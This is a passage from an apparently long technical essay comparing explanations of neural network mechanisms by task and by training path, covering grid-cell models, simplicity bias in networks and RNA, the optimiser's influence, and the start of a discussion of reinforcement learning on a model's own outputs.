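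These experiments support using training history only as evidence when answering the proximate question. None of them could have found two networks with the same weights that worked differently because of their pasts. The timing of grammatical attention gave Chen and colleagues a reason to connect it with grammar when a comparison of finished models had not. Rivière and Trott chose which heads to remove partly by how the heads had changed during training. Such help is very useful in practice. Their larger model has 384 heads, which make 73,536 pairs that might be backing each other up or cancelling out, and far more groups of three or four. Nobody will test them all, but the checkpoints suggest which to test first.

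An ultimate explanation has to include training history. For example, events in the first epochs explain why a photograph classifier has selective neurons in its middle layers that it barely uses. Calling a part "vestigial" is also a historical claim, since it means the part once had a use. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies the word to two layers that make a model perform worse, and compares them to the appendix, "potentially once functional". A test on the finished model can show that the layers are harmful, but showing that they are vestigial requires finding a checkpoint at which they helped.

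The historical claim depends on proximate work. Some philosophers hold that biologists must know what a part was selected for before they can identify what it does now. In *In what sense does 'nothing make sense'*, the philosopher Griffiths separates the two questions and argues that establishing what a part was selected for requires showing what it did for the animal's ancestors. If that required knowing what the part had been selected for in their own ancestors, the inquiry could never begin. So it must be possible to find out directly what a part does, and if biologists can do this for ancestors, they can do it for living animals.

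To learn whether selective neurons mattered in the first epochs, Ranadive and colleagues ablated them in networks from those epochs, treating each network as a complete system. In this respect, a study of training is a series of proximate explanations, like the lineage explanations Calcott described in biology, and it has the weaknesses of the ablations it uses.

Griffiths thinks biologists cannot ignore evolution altogether. They need to know that organisms survive and reproduce to say why digestion is part of a kangaroo's functioning and burning in a bushfire is not. With a network, researchers have to choose which behaviour to explain, and the final weights do not determine which one.

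### A science of training

In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on mechanisms "neglects the ultimate cause of observed structures". Asking why a model gave a certain answer may help a company check its product. But the result covers one set of weights, whereas an account of training could apply to every model trained in a given way.

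They would judge progress by whether researchers can do three increasingly difficult things: predict a property of a model from its training set-up, change course during training when the property is developing badly, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Developers can already forecast the loss quite well from a model's size and the computing power they plan to use, but they can predict most other properties much less well. For instance, nobody knows what share of the training pictures should show women if an image generator is to draw women in each profession as often as they actually work in it, though matching the real share is not enough.

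Some people who work on safety reply that models are already in use, so it makes sense to correct them after training rather than wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that such corrections are often necessary, but think the corrections leave the cause in place. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model's tendency to draw white men.

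This is a strong case for studying ultimate causes, since studying one finished network cannot show what a different training set would have produced. The argument is less convincing when Biderman and colleagues use selective neurons to show that interpretability misleads without history, because ablation of finished networks had already cast doubt on those neurons. But they are careful not to equate their three abilities with understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying enough of them, without knowing why the curve or the recipe works.

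## Explaining a mechanism by its task and explaining it by its path

There are two ways to explain why training produced a mechanism. A task explanation is that a good solution to the task has to work this way. A path explanation describes how this particular network got there: its starting weights, the examples it was trained on, and how each training step changed it. These correspond roughly to Mayr's two senses of "why", "what for?" (task) and "how come?" (path).

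Suppose we add a second weight to the one-weight network, so that it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and it again has to turn 2 into 6. Any two weights whose product is 3 will do this, such as 3 and 1, or 30 and 0.1. The task therefore explains why the product is 3, but not why a and b have the values they do.

Those values depend on the path. If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

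da/dt = −sb and db/dt = −sa

where s depends on the current error. It follows that a² − b² never changes, because the two contributions to its rate of change, −2sab and +2sab, cancel out. If a starts at 2 and b at 0, a² − b² stays at 4, and the weights end at about 2.37 and 1.27. If both start at 0.1, both end at about 1.73. Training on more examples of the same rule, in any order, would make no difference, so a path explanation of the final weights only has to mention the starting weights.

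With weight decay, even the starting weights stop mattering, because decay steadily shrinks a² − b² towards zero. Any network that learns the task therefore ends up with two weights of nearly the same size. One could still recount the steps a particular network took, but other steps would have led to the same result.

The two kinds of explanation predict different results from retraining. If the task explains a mechanism, the mechanism should reappear when researchers change the starting weights or shuffle the examples, and it may disappear when they change the task. If the path explains it, it may disappear when training takes a different path, even on the same task. Modular addition needed both kinds of explanation. The argument about margins and the experiment with XOR both suggest that the task explains the waves, but the starting weights explain which frequency each neuron ended up with.

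### Asking why brains are the way they are

Neuroscientists are particularly interested in task explanations because they cannot rerun evolution to see whether a brain would turn out differently. In 2023, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs proposed training networks instead, in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*. If a network that learns a human task develops a feature also found in the human brain, the brain may have that feature because the task calls for it.

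Their main example is face recognition, which the brain handles in regions that do little else. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. Networks trained on both used general visual processing in their early layers and largely separate parts of their later layers for faces and objects, as the brain does. The researchers had not designed the networks to separate the tasks. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, concluded in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

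Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used the same approach to ask why people see faces in inanimate objects. They trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. Networks whose training included categorising objects represented the illusory faces more like people do. This is better evidence for a task explanation than a single resemblance between a network and a brain, because the study compares networks trained on different tasks.

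Still, a mechanism can appear reliably without being necessary, as Leavitt and Morcos's work on class-selective neurons suggests. To show that recognising both faces and objects *requires* separate parts, one would have to penalise the separation during training and see whether the networks did worse. Without that test, the result shows only that training tends to separate the two, which is a weaker claim than Kanwisher's.

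Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a general reason to expect networks and brains to be alike. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are likely to resemble each other. For instance, almost any network can learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They call this the contravariance principle, and they count task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B.

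By this definition, a harder task cannot have more solutions than an easier one, but the remaining solutions need not be alike. For example, few machines can fly, yet aeroplanes and helicopters do it in quite different ways.

As further evidence, Cao and Yamins note that networks trained only to recognise objects predict how neurons in several of a monkey's visual areas respond to new pictures. Untrained networks predict these responses less well, and so do layers of a trained network that correspond to a different area. Such predictions can go wrong in far more ways than they can go right, so this success would be a remarkable coincidence if the network and the monkey had nothing relevant in common.

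They accept that the approach has limits. They expect a network to resemble the brain if the task has only one solution or if all its solutions are similar, but not if evolution happened to arrive at one of several different solutions. In that case, they write, the outcome was an accident of history and there is in a certain sense no "why". This seems right if "why" means "what for?", but if it means "how come?", there is still an answer, which is the path evolution took.

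### Grid cells and what counts as the task

The best-known dispute about this kind of explanation concerns grid cells. These are neurons in a region next to the hippocampus, and each one fires when the animal is at any of many points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. They belong to a handful of groups, called modules, and the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted relative to one another. Much of the evidence suggests that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, mice became worse at path integration when researchers disrupted their grid cells, but not other spatial cells, by removing a receptor.

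Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement is useful. Suppose an animal in a corridor has to distinguish 60 positions. It would need 60 place cells, which each fire at one position. With three modules of three, four and five cells, whose cells fire in turn and then start again, it needs only twelve cells, because the combination of active cells first repeats after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 positions. Each step forward also moves every module on by one cell, wherever the animal is. Twelve cells that fired at scattered positions could also distinguish 60 positions, but the animal would have to learn separately how each combination changes after a step.

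In 2018 Banino and colleagues trained an artificial network to path-integrate and reported that some of its units fired in grid-like patterns. Cueva and Wei found grid-like units at about the same time, although theirs were often square rather than hexagonal. Such results led to the claim that networks that learn to path-integrate will generally develop grid cells, perhaps only if their activity cannot be negative. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction* (2023) calls this claim the path integration hypothesis.

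In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained networks under many settings to test whether learning to path-integrate produces grid cells. The networks almost always learned to path-integrate but almost never developed grid cells. Grid cells appeared only when the researchers carefully chose what the network had to output. In the MIT McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete explains that relaxing any of these output requirements usually removed the grid cells, though the networks still solved the task.

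Many of the networks with hexagonal grids did not have to output their coordinates. They had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, and the shape of those cells turned out to be crucial. A natural choice is a Gaussian, a smooth bump that fades with distance. The networks that produced grid cells mostly used a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bump minus a broader one. If the bumps have widths of 1 and 2 and equal volume, the strength of a wave of frequency k in this shape is

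exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

This is zero when k is 0, peaks at about 0.47 when k is 0.96, and falls to 0.14 when k is 2. The strongest wave therefore repeats about every 6.5 units of distance. In a single Gaussian, the strongest wave has a frequency of zero, so it never repeats. The difference of Gaussians thus gives the network a specific spacing to reproduce, and requiring activity to be non-negative then favours hexagons over squares.

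Details of the path could also matter. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) describes an attempt to repeat Banino and colleagues' experiment. Grid patterns appeared at the original batch size of ten examples per step and became much rarer with larger batches. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) obtained grid cells in navigating networks with suitable training settings, but also found grid-like behaviour in networks whose tasks had nothing to do with space. If that is right, finding a grid-like unit is weak evidence that training on navigation produced it. Dorrell and Whittington also mention a concern that Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

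Sorscher and colleagues, who had used differences of Gaussians, published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer's group answered it twice. Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for careful tuning is fatal, since the brain could have the right settings. They consider it more serious that real place cells look more like plain Gaussians. Other researchers obtained grids by requiring the network to preserve distances, so that the distance between the activity patterns for two nearby positions roughly matches the distance between the positions. They first did this by adding a term to the loss, but *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) builds the requirement into the network.

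Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration helps explain grid cells, but only in combination with other requirements. They calculated the best code for position when activity cannot be negative and its overall size is fixed. The answer depends on the number of neurons, whether the code has to support path integration, and how one measures its quality. A linear measure keeps rewarding the code for separating two positions further even when they are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear measure rewards it only for separating positions that are still easy to confuse.

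| Neurons | Measure of quality | Path integration required? | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Either | Either | Place cells |
| Few | Linear | No | Place cells |
| Few | Linear | Yes | One module of grid cells |
| Few | Nonlinear | No | Cells that each fire at several scattered places |
| Few | Nonlinear | Yes | Several modules of grid cells, as in rats |

This is a much better task explanation than "networks that navigate develop grid cells", because it lets us predict what would happen if each requirement changed. Dorrell's own models are among the best in the review, but so is a later model by Schaeffer and colleagues, who had criticised the earlier claim. Like the argument about margins, the table describes the best codes, which training may not find.

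The dispute was largely about what to count as the task. The task explains the grids quite well if it includes everything the loss measured, because copying differences of Gaussians was part of that. Navigation doesn't explain the grids, since most networks navigated without them. People who train a network to learn about rats need the explanation to involve navigation, or at least something that rats also do.

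In a rat, a second population of grid cells, which also respond to the direction the animal is facing, appears to shift the active cells along as the animal moves. In ordinary recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each step, researchers found that units firing in parallel bands did this instead. The networks could path-integrate (track their position from their movements) without their grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington regard the difference as an open puzzle. Someone who compared only the hexagonal firing patterns would have wrongly concluded that the network and the rat work the same way.

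### When the path can be left out

An explanation can leave out the path if different paths lead to the same mechanism. In the two-weight network, for example, it can leave out the starting weights if there is weight decay but not otherwise. Checking this in a larger network first requires deciding which parts of the set-up belong to the task, which paths to try, and how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same.

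*Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) shows that the condition can fail badly even in a tiny network. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 networks with two neurons and four weights, each from a different random start. The neurons' activity began at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) ten units of time later. In some networks the activity settled near the target and stayed there. In others it kept circling a loop that passed near the target, or passed through the target and then faded to zero. The loss depended only on where the activity was at time 10, so any of these behaviors could give a low loss. Turner and colleagues traced the differences to the starting weights.

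They then trained 400 networks on each of three harder tasks. In one, the network received two pulses between 20 and 50 time steps apart, then had to produce its own pulse after the same delay. Some networks used one pattern of activity to time the first wait and a different pattern for the second. Others started a countdown from the longest delay at the first pulse, and the second pulse moved them to another point in it. These networks produced their output even without a second pulse. Most of the 400 networks fell into four types.

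These results disagree with an earlier study of thousands of trained recurrent networks, which found that their underlying computations were mostly the same. Turner and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and their use of unexpected inputs. They add that a harder task places more constraints on a network, as Cao and Yamins say, but may also allow more strategies.

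Comparing weights is a poor way to check whether two networks share a mechanism, because renumbering the neurons changes the list of weights but not the computation. Comparing outputs on familiar inputs is also a poor test, because training makes those outputs the same. Turner and colleagues tested their networks on longer delays than in training, and wrote a program that reduced each network's activity to a small diagram of its states and the inputs that move it between them. For other networks, one could disable corresponding parts and see whether the same errors follow.

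The number of runs matters too. If 20 retrained networks all contain a mechanism, up to nearly 14 per cent of runs could still lack it, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 400 networks, this limit falls to about 0.75 per cent. Nobody can afford 400 training runs of a large language model, so claims that such a model had to develop some mechanism usually rest on smaller models or on a few large ones.

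The routes also have to differ in ways that might affect the result. Twenty runs from random starting weights are weak evidence about what happens when a network starts from pretrained weights. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that pretrained networks can learn from a few examples and combine familiar ideas in ways that networks trained from scratch often cannot. Some researchers conclude that the two should count as different kinds of learner.

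Even if every training path leads to the same mechanism, other good solutions may exist, since all the paths might be biased towards this one. Researchers can test this by building a different solution by hand, or by penalising the mechanism during training, and seeing whether the network still performs as well. Getting the same mechanism on retraining justifies leaving the path out of the explanation, but researchers need this further test to show that the task required the mechanism.

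### A theory of training

A path explanation can cover training in general rather than a single run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a general theory of training is emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. Just as forces move objects through space, the gradients produced together by the data, the objective and the architecture move a network through the space of possible weights. They attribute the difficulty of explaining training to its complexity, since researchers can record every weight and gradient.

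Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. The two-weight network is the smallest example of one such class, the deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. Because a² − b² stays constant, we can calculate where a run will end from its starting weights without following the run. The equations that He and colleagues derived for modular addition allow much the same kind of prediction for a neuron's competing frequencies. In both cases the theory shows which facts about the path matter, so an explanation can omit the rest.

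Simon and colleagues also point to simple laws, such as those developers use to forecast a network's loss, and to progress in isolating the effects of settings like the step size. But they acknowledge that understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice.

The theory they have in mind would mostly describe broad averages, and they expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. It might predict how quickly a language model's loss falls without predicting which attention head will learn to follow adjectives. Researchers would still have to study the particular run to explain a mechanism that depends on the details of the starting weights.

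Networks with different designs and tasks often develop similar representations and biases. If this holds widely, explanations of many mechanisms can leave out the path. But the similarities may come from gradient descent, since nearly all these networks were trained with some form of it, so they would not show that the tasks required those mechanisms. Explaining the mechanisms would require knowing both the task and which solutions gradient descent tends to reach when several would work equally well.

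## Biases in which computations training can reach

A network that receives seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer can receive 2⁷ = 128 different combinations of inputs. A function here is a complete list of answers, one for each combination. If researchers train the network on 64 of the combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) give the right answer on all 64 and differ only on the rest. A large enough network can represent nearly all of these functions, and any of them could bring the training loss close to zero. A function's low loss therefore cannot explain why training reached that function and not another.

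Biologists who stress developmental bias make the same objection to explanations that mention only selection, but they still argue about how biased real variation is. That question is easier to settle for networks. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the 64 training inputs would do no better than chance on the other 64. Trained networks often do much better than chance on new inputs, so they must reach some functions more readily than others that fit equally well. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias, and they disagree about where it comes from.

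### How a change in one output spreads to others

Standard evolutionary theory handles developmental bias through genetic correlations. The biologist Russell Lande published the equation for this in 1979, Δz = Gβ, where Δz is the change in each trait's average, β is the selection on each trait, and G describes how the traits vary together. If two traits each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, selection of 0.2 on the first alone raises the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.18.

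A similar equation holds for a network's outputs. Each step of gradient descent changes the output for every input that depends on the altered weights, including inputs that were not in the training data. For small steps, the result is

Δf = −ηK × (slope of the loss with respect to each output)

where Δf is the change in the outputs and η is the step size. K is a table called the neural tangent kernel, with an entry for each pair of inputs. To find an entry, one works out how steeply each of the two outputs rises with each weight, multiplies the two slopes weight by weight, and adds up the products. The entry is large if the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction.

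For example, a network with two weights, both starting at 0, might multiply the first input number by one weight and the second by the other, then add the results. Input A is (1, 0) and input B is (0.9, 0.44). The slopes are then the input numbers, so the entry for A and B is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.44 = 0.9, and the entry for each input with itself is about 1. Suppose the only training example is A, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the output for A from 0 to 0.2 and also raises the output for B from 0 to 0.18. By the end of training, the outputs are 1 for A and 0.9 for B.

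Training on B as well can undo this, but slowly. If both inputs should give 1, the errors fall below half their starting size after two steps. If A should give 1 and B should give −1, the same reduction takes 35 steps, because each correction to one output largely cancels the correction to the other. The network can learn either pattern, but in a short training run it would learn only the first.

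Frank (2025) compares selection with learning algorithms more generally. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the change in a system's parameters as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M determines how far the system moves in response. The term b includes momentum, the carrying over of earlier steps, and is not the same as inductive bias. The term ξ is noise. Lande's equation has the form Mf, where M contains the covariances between traits. Newton's method, a standard way of finding a maximum or minimum, also has this form, and its M depends on how sharply the performance surface curves.

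Frank compares traits with weights. In plain gradient descent, M is then the step size, which is the same for every weight, so nothing corresponds to the 0.9 correlation. Outputs seem a closer match to traits, because the loss acts on outputs much as selection acts on bodies rather than genes. The correlation appears when one calculates how a change in the weights affects the outputs.

The parallel is limited in several other ways:

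- G measures differences between living individuals. If they were all genetically identical, G would be zero and selection could change nothing. K needs only one network.
- Strong selection uses up variation, as Frank points out, and so slows further change in the same direction. In the two-weight network, K is the same after training as before.
- Evolution sets its own covariances, whereas the designers of a learning algorithm choose its metric. They can replace plain gradient descent with a method that rescales the steps.

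Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. Two processes that fit it can favour different results. Like Svensson's appeal to G, the equation can represent a bias but does not explain why the bias takes the form it does.

In most networks K also changes during training. Simon and colleagues describe how each weight barely moves and K stays nearly constant in very wide networks with one way of scaling the weights. This makes training much easier to analyse, but such networks do not develop new internal features, and theories based on them often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. With a different scaling, the features change and K changes with them. So K and G usually predict the next training step better than they predict the final result.

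### Why random weights favour simple functions

Another way to find out which functions a network reaches easily is to skip training, draw the weights at random many times, and count how often each function results. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones were simple. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸) were equally likely, even the ten billion draws in their largest sample would almost certainly never have produced the same function twice.

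A function is simple here if it has a short description. "Always answer no" describes all 128 answers, while a list with no pattern has to be written out in full. The length of the shortest description, in bits, is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate it in general, so the researchers estimated it from how much a standard compression method shortened the list of answers.

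There is a general reason why complex functions should be rare. Suppose random weights produce a certain function at least one time in a thousand. At most a thousand functions can be that common, so a number of about ten bits is enough to pick this one out. Anyone who has the recipe for drawing the weights and running the network can use that number to reconstruct the function. The recipe is short and the same for every function, so the function has a short description. A function without a short description therefore cannot be common. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of this kind:

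P(f) ≤ 2^(−aC(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and C(f) is its estimated complexity. The constants a and b depend on the kind of network but not on the function. If a were 1 and b were 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would have a probability of at most about one in a million, and one with 100 bits at most about one in 10³⁰.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. The experiment was needed to show a bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the curve that fitted their counts to estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of this range is extrapolated, because they could count only functions common enough to appear.

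In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this bias to test whether it is what makes networks do well on new inputs. In networks with a certain type of unit, drawing the random weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

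Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and random weights are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8C), where C is the complexity in bits, functions of 120 bits are together about a million times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

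Widening the range also changes the starting weights, which could affect the result in other ways. To check their explanation, Mingard and colleagues combined how often random weights gave functions of each complexity with how well the best of those functions fitted the data. For both kinds of network, this calculation quite accurately predicted the complexity of the functions that training reached. Widening the range likewise made networks worse at classifying new images on two standard image datasets, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

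### The same pattern in evolution

Biologists have found a similar bias in RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape as some of its units pair up. Computers can predict the pairing fairly well for short chains, so researchers can find out which shapes random sequences would produce. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* (Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2021) compared these predicted shapes with the shapes of natural RNA in a large database.

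For chains of 126 units, they estimate that about 10¹² broad shapes are possible. The natural molecules had only 68 of them, and a million random sequences produced all 68. Across the six lengths they studied, a shape's frequency in the database was strongly correlated with its frequency among random sequences (0.86 to 0.95). This is surprising because random sampling ignores selection, and an RNA molecule's shape affects what it does.

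The database may not represent nature perfectly. For example, the shape that includes transfer RNA is overrepresented, which Dingle and colleagues attribute to researchers' interest in it. Dingle and colleagues also used the same folding program for natural and random sequences, but they got similar results from a second database that determines shapes differently. Describing the shapes in finer detail would require more random sequences, though still a tiny fraction of those possible.

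Selection could still have favoured rare shapes if they had appeared in time. *The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) explains why they often do not. In its models, the time a phenotype takes to first appear in a population is roughly inversely proportional to the number of genotypes that produce it. If one shape is a million times as common as another among random sequences, it will typically appear a million times sooner. It may then spread through the population before the rarer shape appears at all, even if the rarer shape would have been fitter.

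Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that many maps from genes to phenotypes should satisfy the same bound on probability as networks. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* cites evidence for a bias towards simplicity in RNA, in a model of how proteins assemble into complexes, and in a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast. This bias may explain why so many protein complexes are symmetrical, since symmetrical structures have shorter descriptions.

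These results support developmental bias much more firmly than the axolotl's toes did, because researchers can list the shapes that could have evolved but did not. But folding is a very simplified form of development, and the results may not carry over to limbs. Ard Louis co-wrote all the RNA and network studies described here except those by Frank and Simon, so the agreement among his studies is not independent confirmation.

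Dingle and colleagues point out another difference between RNA shapes and limbs. They would expect the common RNA shapes to reappear if evolution ran again, but land vertebrates might have a different number of digits, since they probably have five because of the path evolution happened to take long ago. Similarly, a network retrained from new starting weights would still be biased toward simple functions, but a given neuron in a network trained on modular addition might have a different frequency.

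### Simple patterns first

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Simon and colleagues trace one explanation to work on deep linear networks, which learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first. The two-weight network shows why, since it learned what A and B had in common in two steps but took 35 to learn the difference between them. Refinetti and colleagues reported in 2023 that image classifiers first rely on simple statistics, such as averages and how pairs of values vary together, and only later use more intricate patterns. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues found further evidence for this order in both image classifiers and language models.

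In language models, the order can be seen in how they predict words. Trott describes a study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who compared models of about 124 million weights with much simpler programs that predict a word by counting. The simplest program uses only how common each word is. The next counts pairs, so it can use the fact that "York" often follows "New", and others count sequences of three, four or five words. At about training step 1,000, the language models' predictions most resembled those of the program that counts single words. Later they most resembled those of the program that counts pairs, and then those of the programs that count longer sequences, in order of length. Eventually the models generalised in ways that no such counting could reproduce.

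Part of this order comes from the data. Giving common words a higher probability improves predictions in nearly every sentence, whereas learning a rule about a rare construction improves them in very few, so the gradient for the common words is larger. The objective is the same throughout training, so explaining the order also requires knowing how the patterns are distributed in the text and how easily the network can represent them.

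Trott reports that Fehlauer and colleagues compared models trained on the same text in the same order from different starting weights. The models' predictions quickly became more similar, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, especially in larger models. Trott suggests that the models agree early because they learn simple word statistics, and later because they reach a shared account of the language, but calls this explanation speculative.

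The order in which training finds solutions affects the final network when an early solution removes the pressure to find another. In modular addition, memorising removed that pressure until weight decay moved the networks to a different solution. This resembles the arrival of the frequent, except that the network may already be close to a better solution when training has almost stopped moving it there.

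The training text can also change which solution a network learns. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the variety of sentence structures in the text determined whether models learned rules based on grammatical structure or shortcuts based on surface features. So the architecture's biases alone are not enough to predict what a network will learn.

### How much comes from the optimiser

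The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights, such as gradient descent. Its influence has been hard to separate from that of the architecture, because nearly every trained network has had both. One test compares gradient descent with a cruder method, blind variation followed by selection. Researchers draw random weights, discard every network that gets a training example wrong, and see what the remaining networks do on new examples. If gradient descent reaches the same functions, its directed steps make the search faster but have little effect on which functions it finds.

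Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. They trained their main network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Drawing random weights until some fitted all 10,000 images was infeasible, so they estimated what this would have produced with a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

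There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the results from both gradient descent and random sampling. The probabilities of these labellings typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the two methods. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other networks, data and optimisers, and concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias.

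They also trained networks under the approximation that K stays constant. Networks trained this way missed labellings that made up about a third of what ordinary gradient descent found, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on a fixed K.

The evidence that the optimiser influences which computations a network learns comes mostly from differences that random sampling does not predict. Simon and colleagues review evidence that larger steps and smaller batches push a network towards flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. They also describe how the scale of the starting weights and outputs can determine whether a network develops new features. In modular addition, weight decay determined whether a network generalised, so the optimiser clearly did more than refine a solution already fixed by the architecture.

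The two sides are partly answering different questions. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues separated the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of how to make a reasonably good network better. They claim that the bias towards simple functions answers the first. They accept that gradient descent can add other useful biases, and think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from these. This division seems fair for digits and short lists of yes-or-no answers, but less clearly so for large language models, where nobody can compare training with random sampling.

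### Proximate, ultimate or both

Dickins and Barton treated developmental bias as a difference in proximate machinery. Dingle and colleagues disagree. Using Mayr's terms, they call the bias "the ultimate, and not merely the proximate cause" for RNA shapes. One of their examples is the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself and has evolved more than once. Selection explains why self-cutting molecules evolved, but not why the same shape kept appearing, since other shapes could probably have done the cutting. Dingle and colleagues propose that this shape recurred because it is easy to find.

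The same division works for the network with seven inputs. The objective explains why it gets the 64 training inputs right, but not why it learned a simple function rather than a complex one that also fits, because both functions satisfy the objective. An explanation of that has to include the inductive bias. Both explanations are about how the network came to have its present weights, so inductive bias is an ultimate cause.

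The architecture is both an ultimate and a proximate cause. The finished network computes its answers using the same connections that made simple functions easy to reach during training. The optimiser is only an ultimate cause, because its step size and batch size have no further effect once training has fixed the weights.

If the bias comes mainly from the architecture, researchers can learn a good deal about why training reached a certain kind of function without any record of the training. They can fill the finished network's architecture with random weights and see which functions are common. To the extent that the bias comes from the optimiser, they need to know how the training was done. In either case, they would not learn why a particular run ended with its particular weights.

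Engineers introduced max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to make networks better at recognising images. When Mingard and colleagues added it to an image network in their 2020 experiments, the most accurate labelling the network found became more probable, both under random sampling and after training. If engineers keep such designs because they work, their choices help to explain the architecture's bias, which in turn helps to explain the trained network.

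## Networks that help to make their own training data

The outputs of many networks later become training data, for the same network or its successors. Mayr assumed that causation runs one way, as it does for his warbler, which does not change the winter it escapes, and for a network that learns to label a fixed set of photographs, which does not change the photographs. When outputs become training data, this assumption needs checking, and it helps to identify exactly what feeds back in each case.

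Sometimes a network changes the behaviour available for training but not the standard for judging it. This is closer to developmental bias than to niche construction. It is niche construction only if the network also changes the standard, as earthworms change the soil in which they evolve.

### Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs

In pretraining, a network learns from text that already exists. In reinforcement learning it writes the text itself, and the reward determines what happens to the weights. The basic update is

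Δw = η × (R − b) × ∇ log p(y)

Here y is the network's answer, p(y) is the probability it gave that answer, R is the reward and η is the step size. The baseline b is typically something like the average reward for answers to the same question. The gradient ∇ log p(y) is the direction of weight change that makes y more probable. The weights move in that direction if the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction if it is below. Averaged over many answers, these updates follow the slope of the expected reward, which researchers call the policy gradient (a policy is a rule for choosing outputs or actions).

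Pretraining uses nearly the same update, except that y is a passage from the training text and the factor (R − b) is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the network's current weights determine which y it learns from.

An answer that the network never produces receives no reward, so training cannot reinforce it. Suppose the network makes eight attempts at each problem, and a useful habit, such as checking its arithmetic, appears in one attempt in a hundred. The chance that at least one attempt at a problem shows the habit is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7 per cent. Otherwise, the rewards for that problem contain no information about whether checking helps. If the habit appears in one attempt in ten thousand, the chance falls to 0.08 per cent.

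Rare behaviour grows slowly even with unlimited attempts. Suppose a network chooses between two behaviours, the better one with probability p, and a single weight sets the logarithm of the odds. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that weight is

p(1 − p) × (difference in reward)

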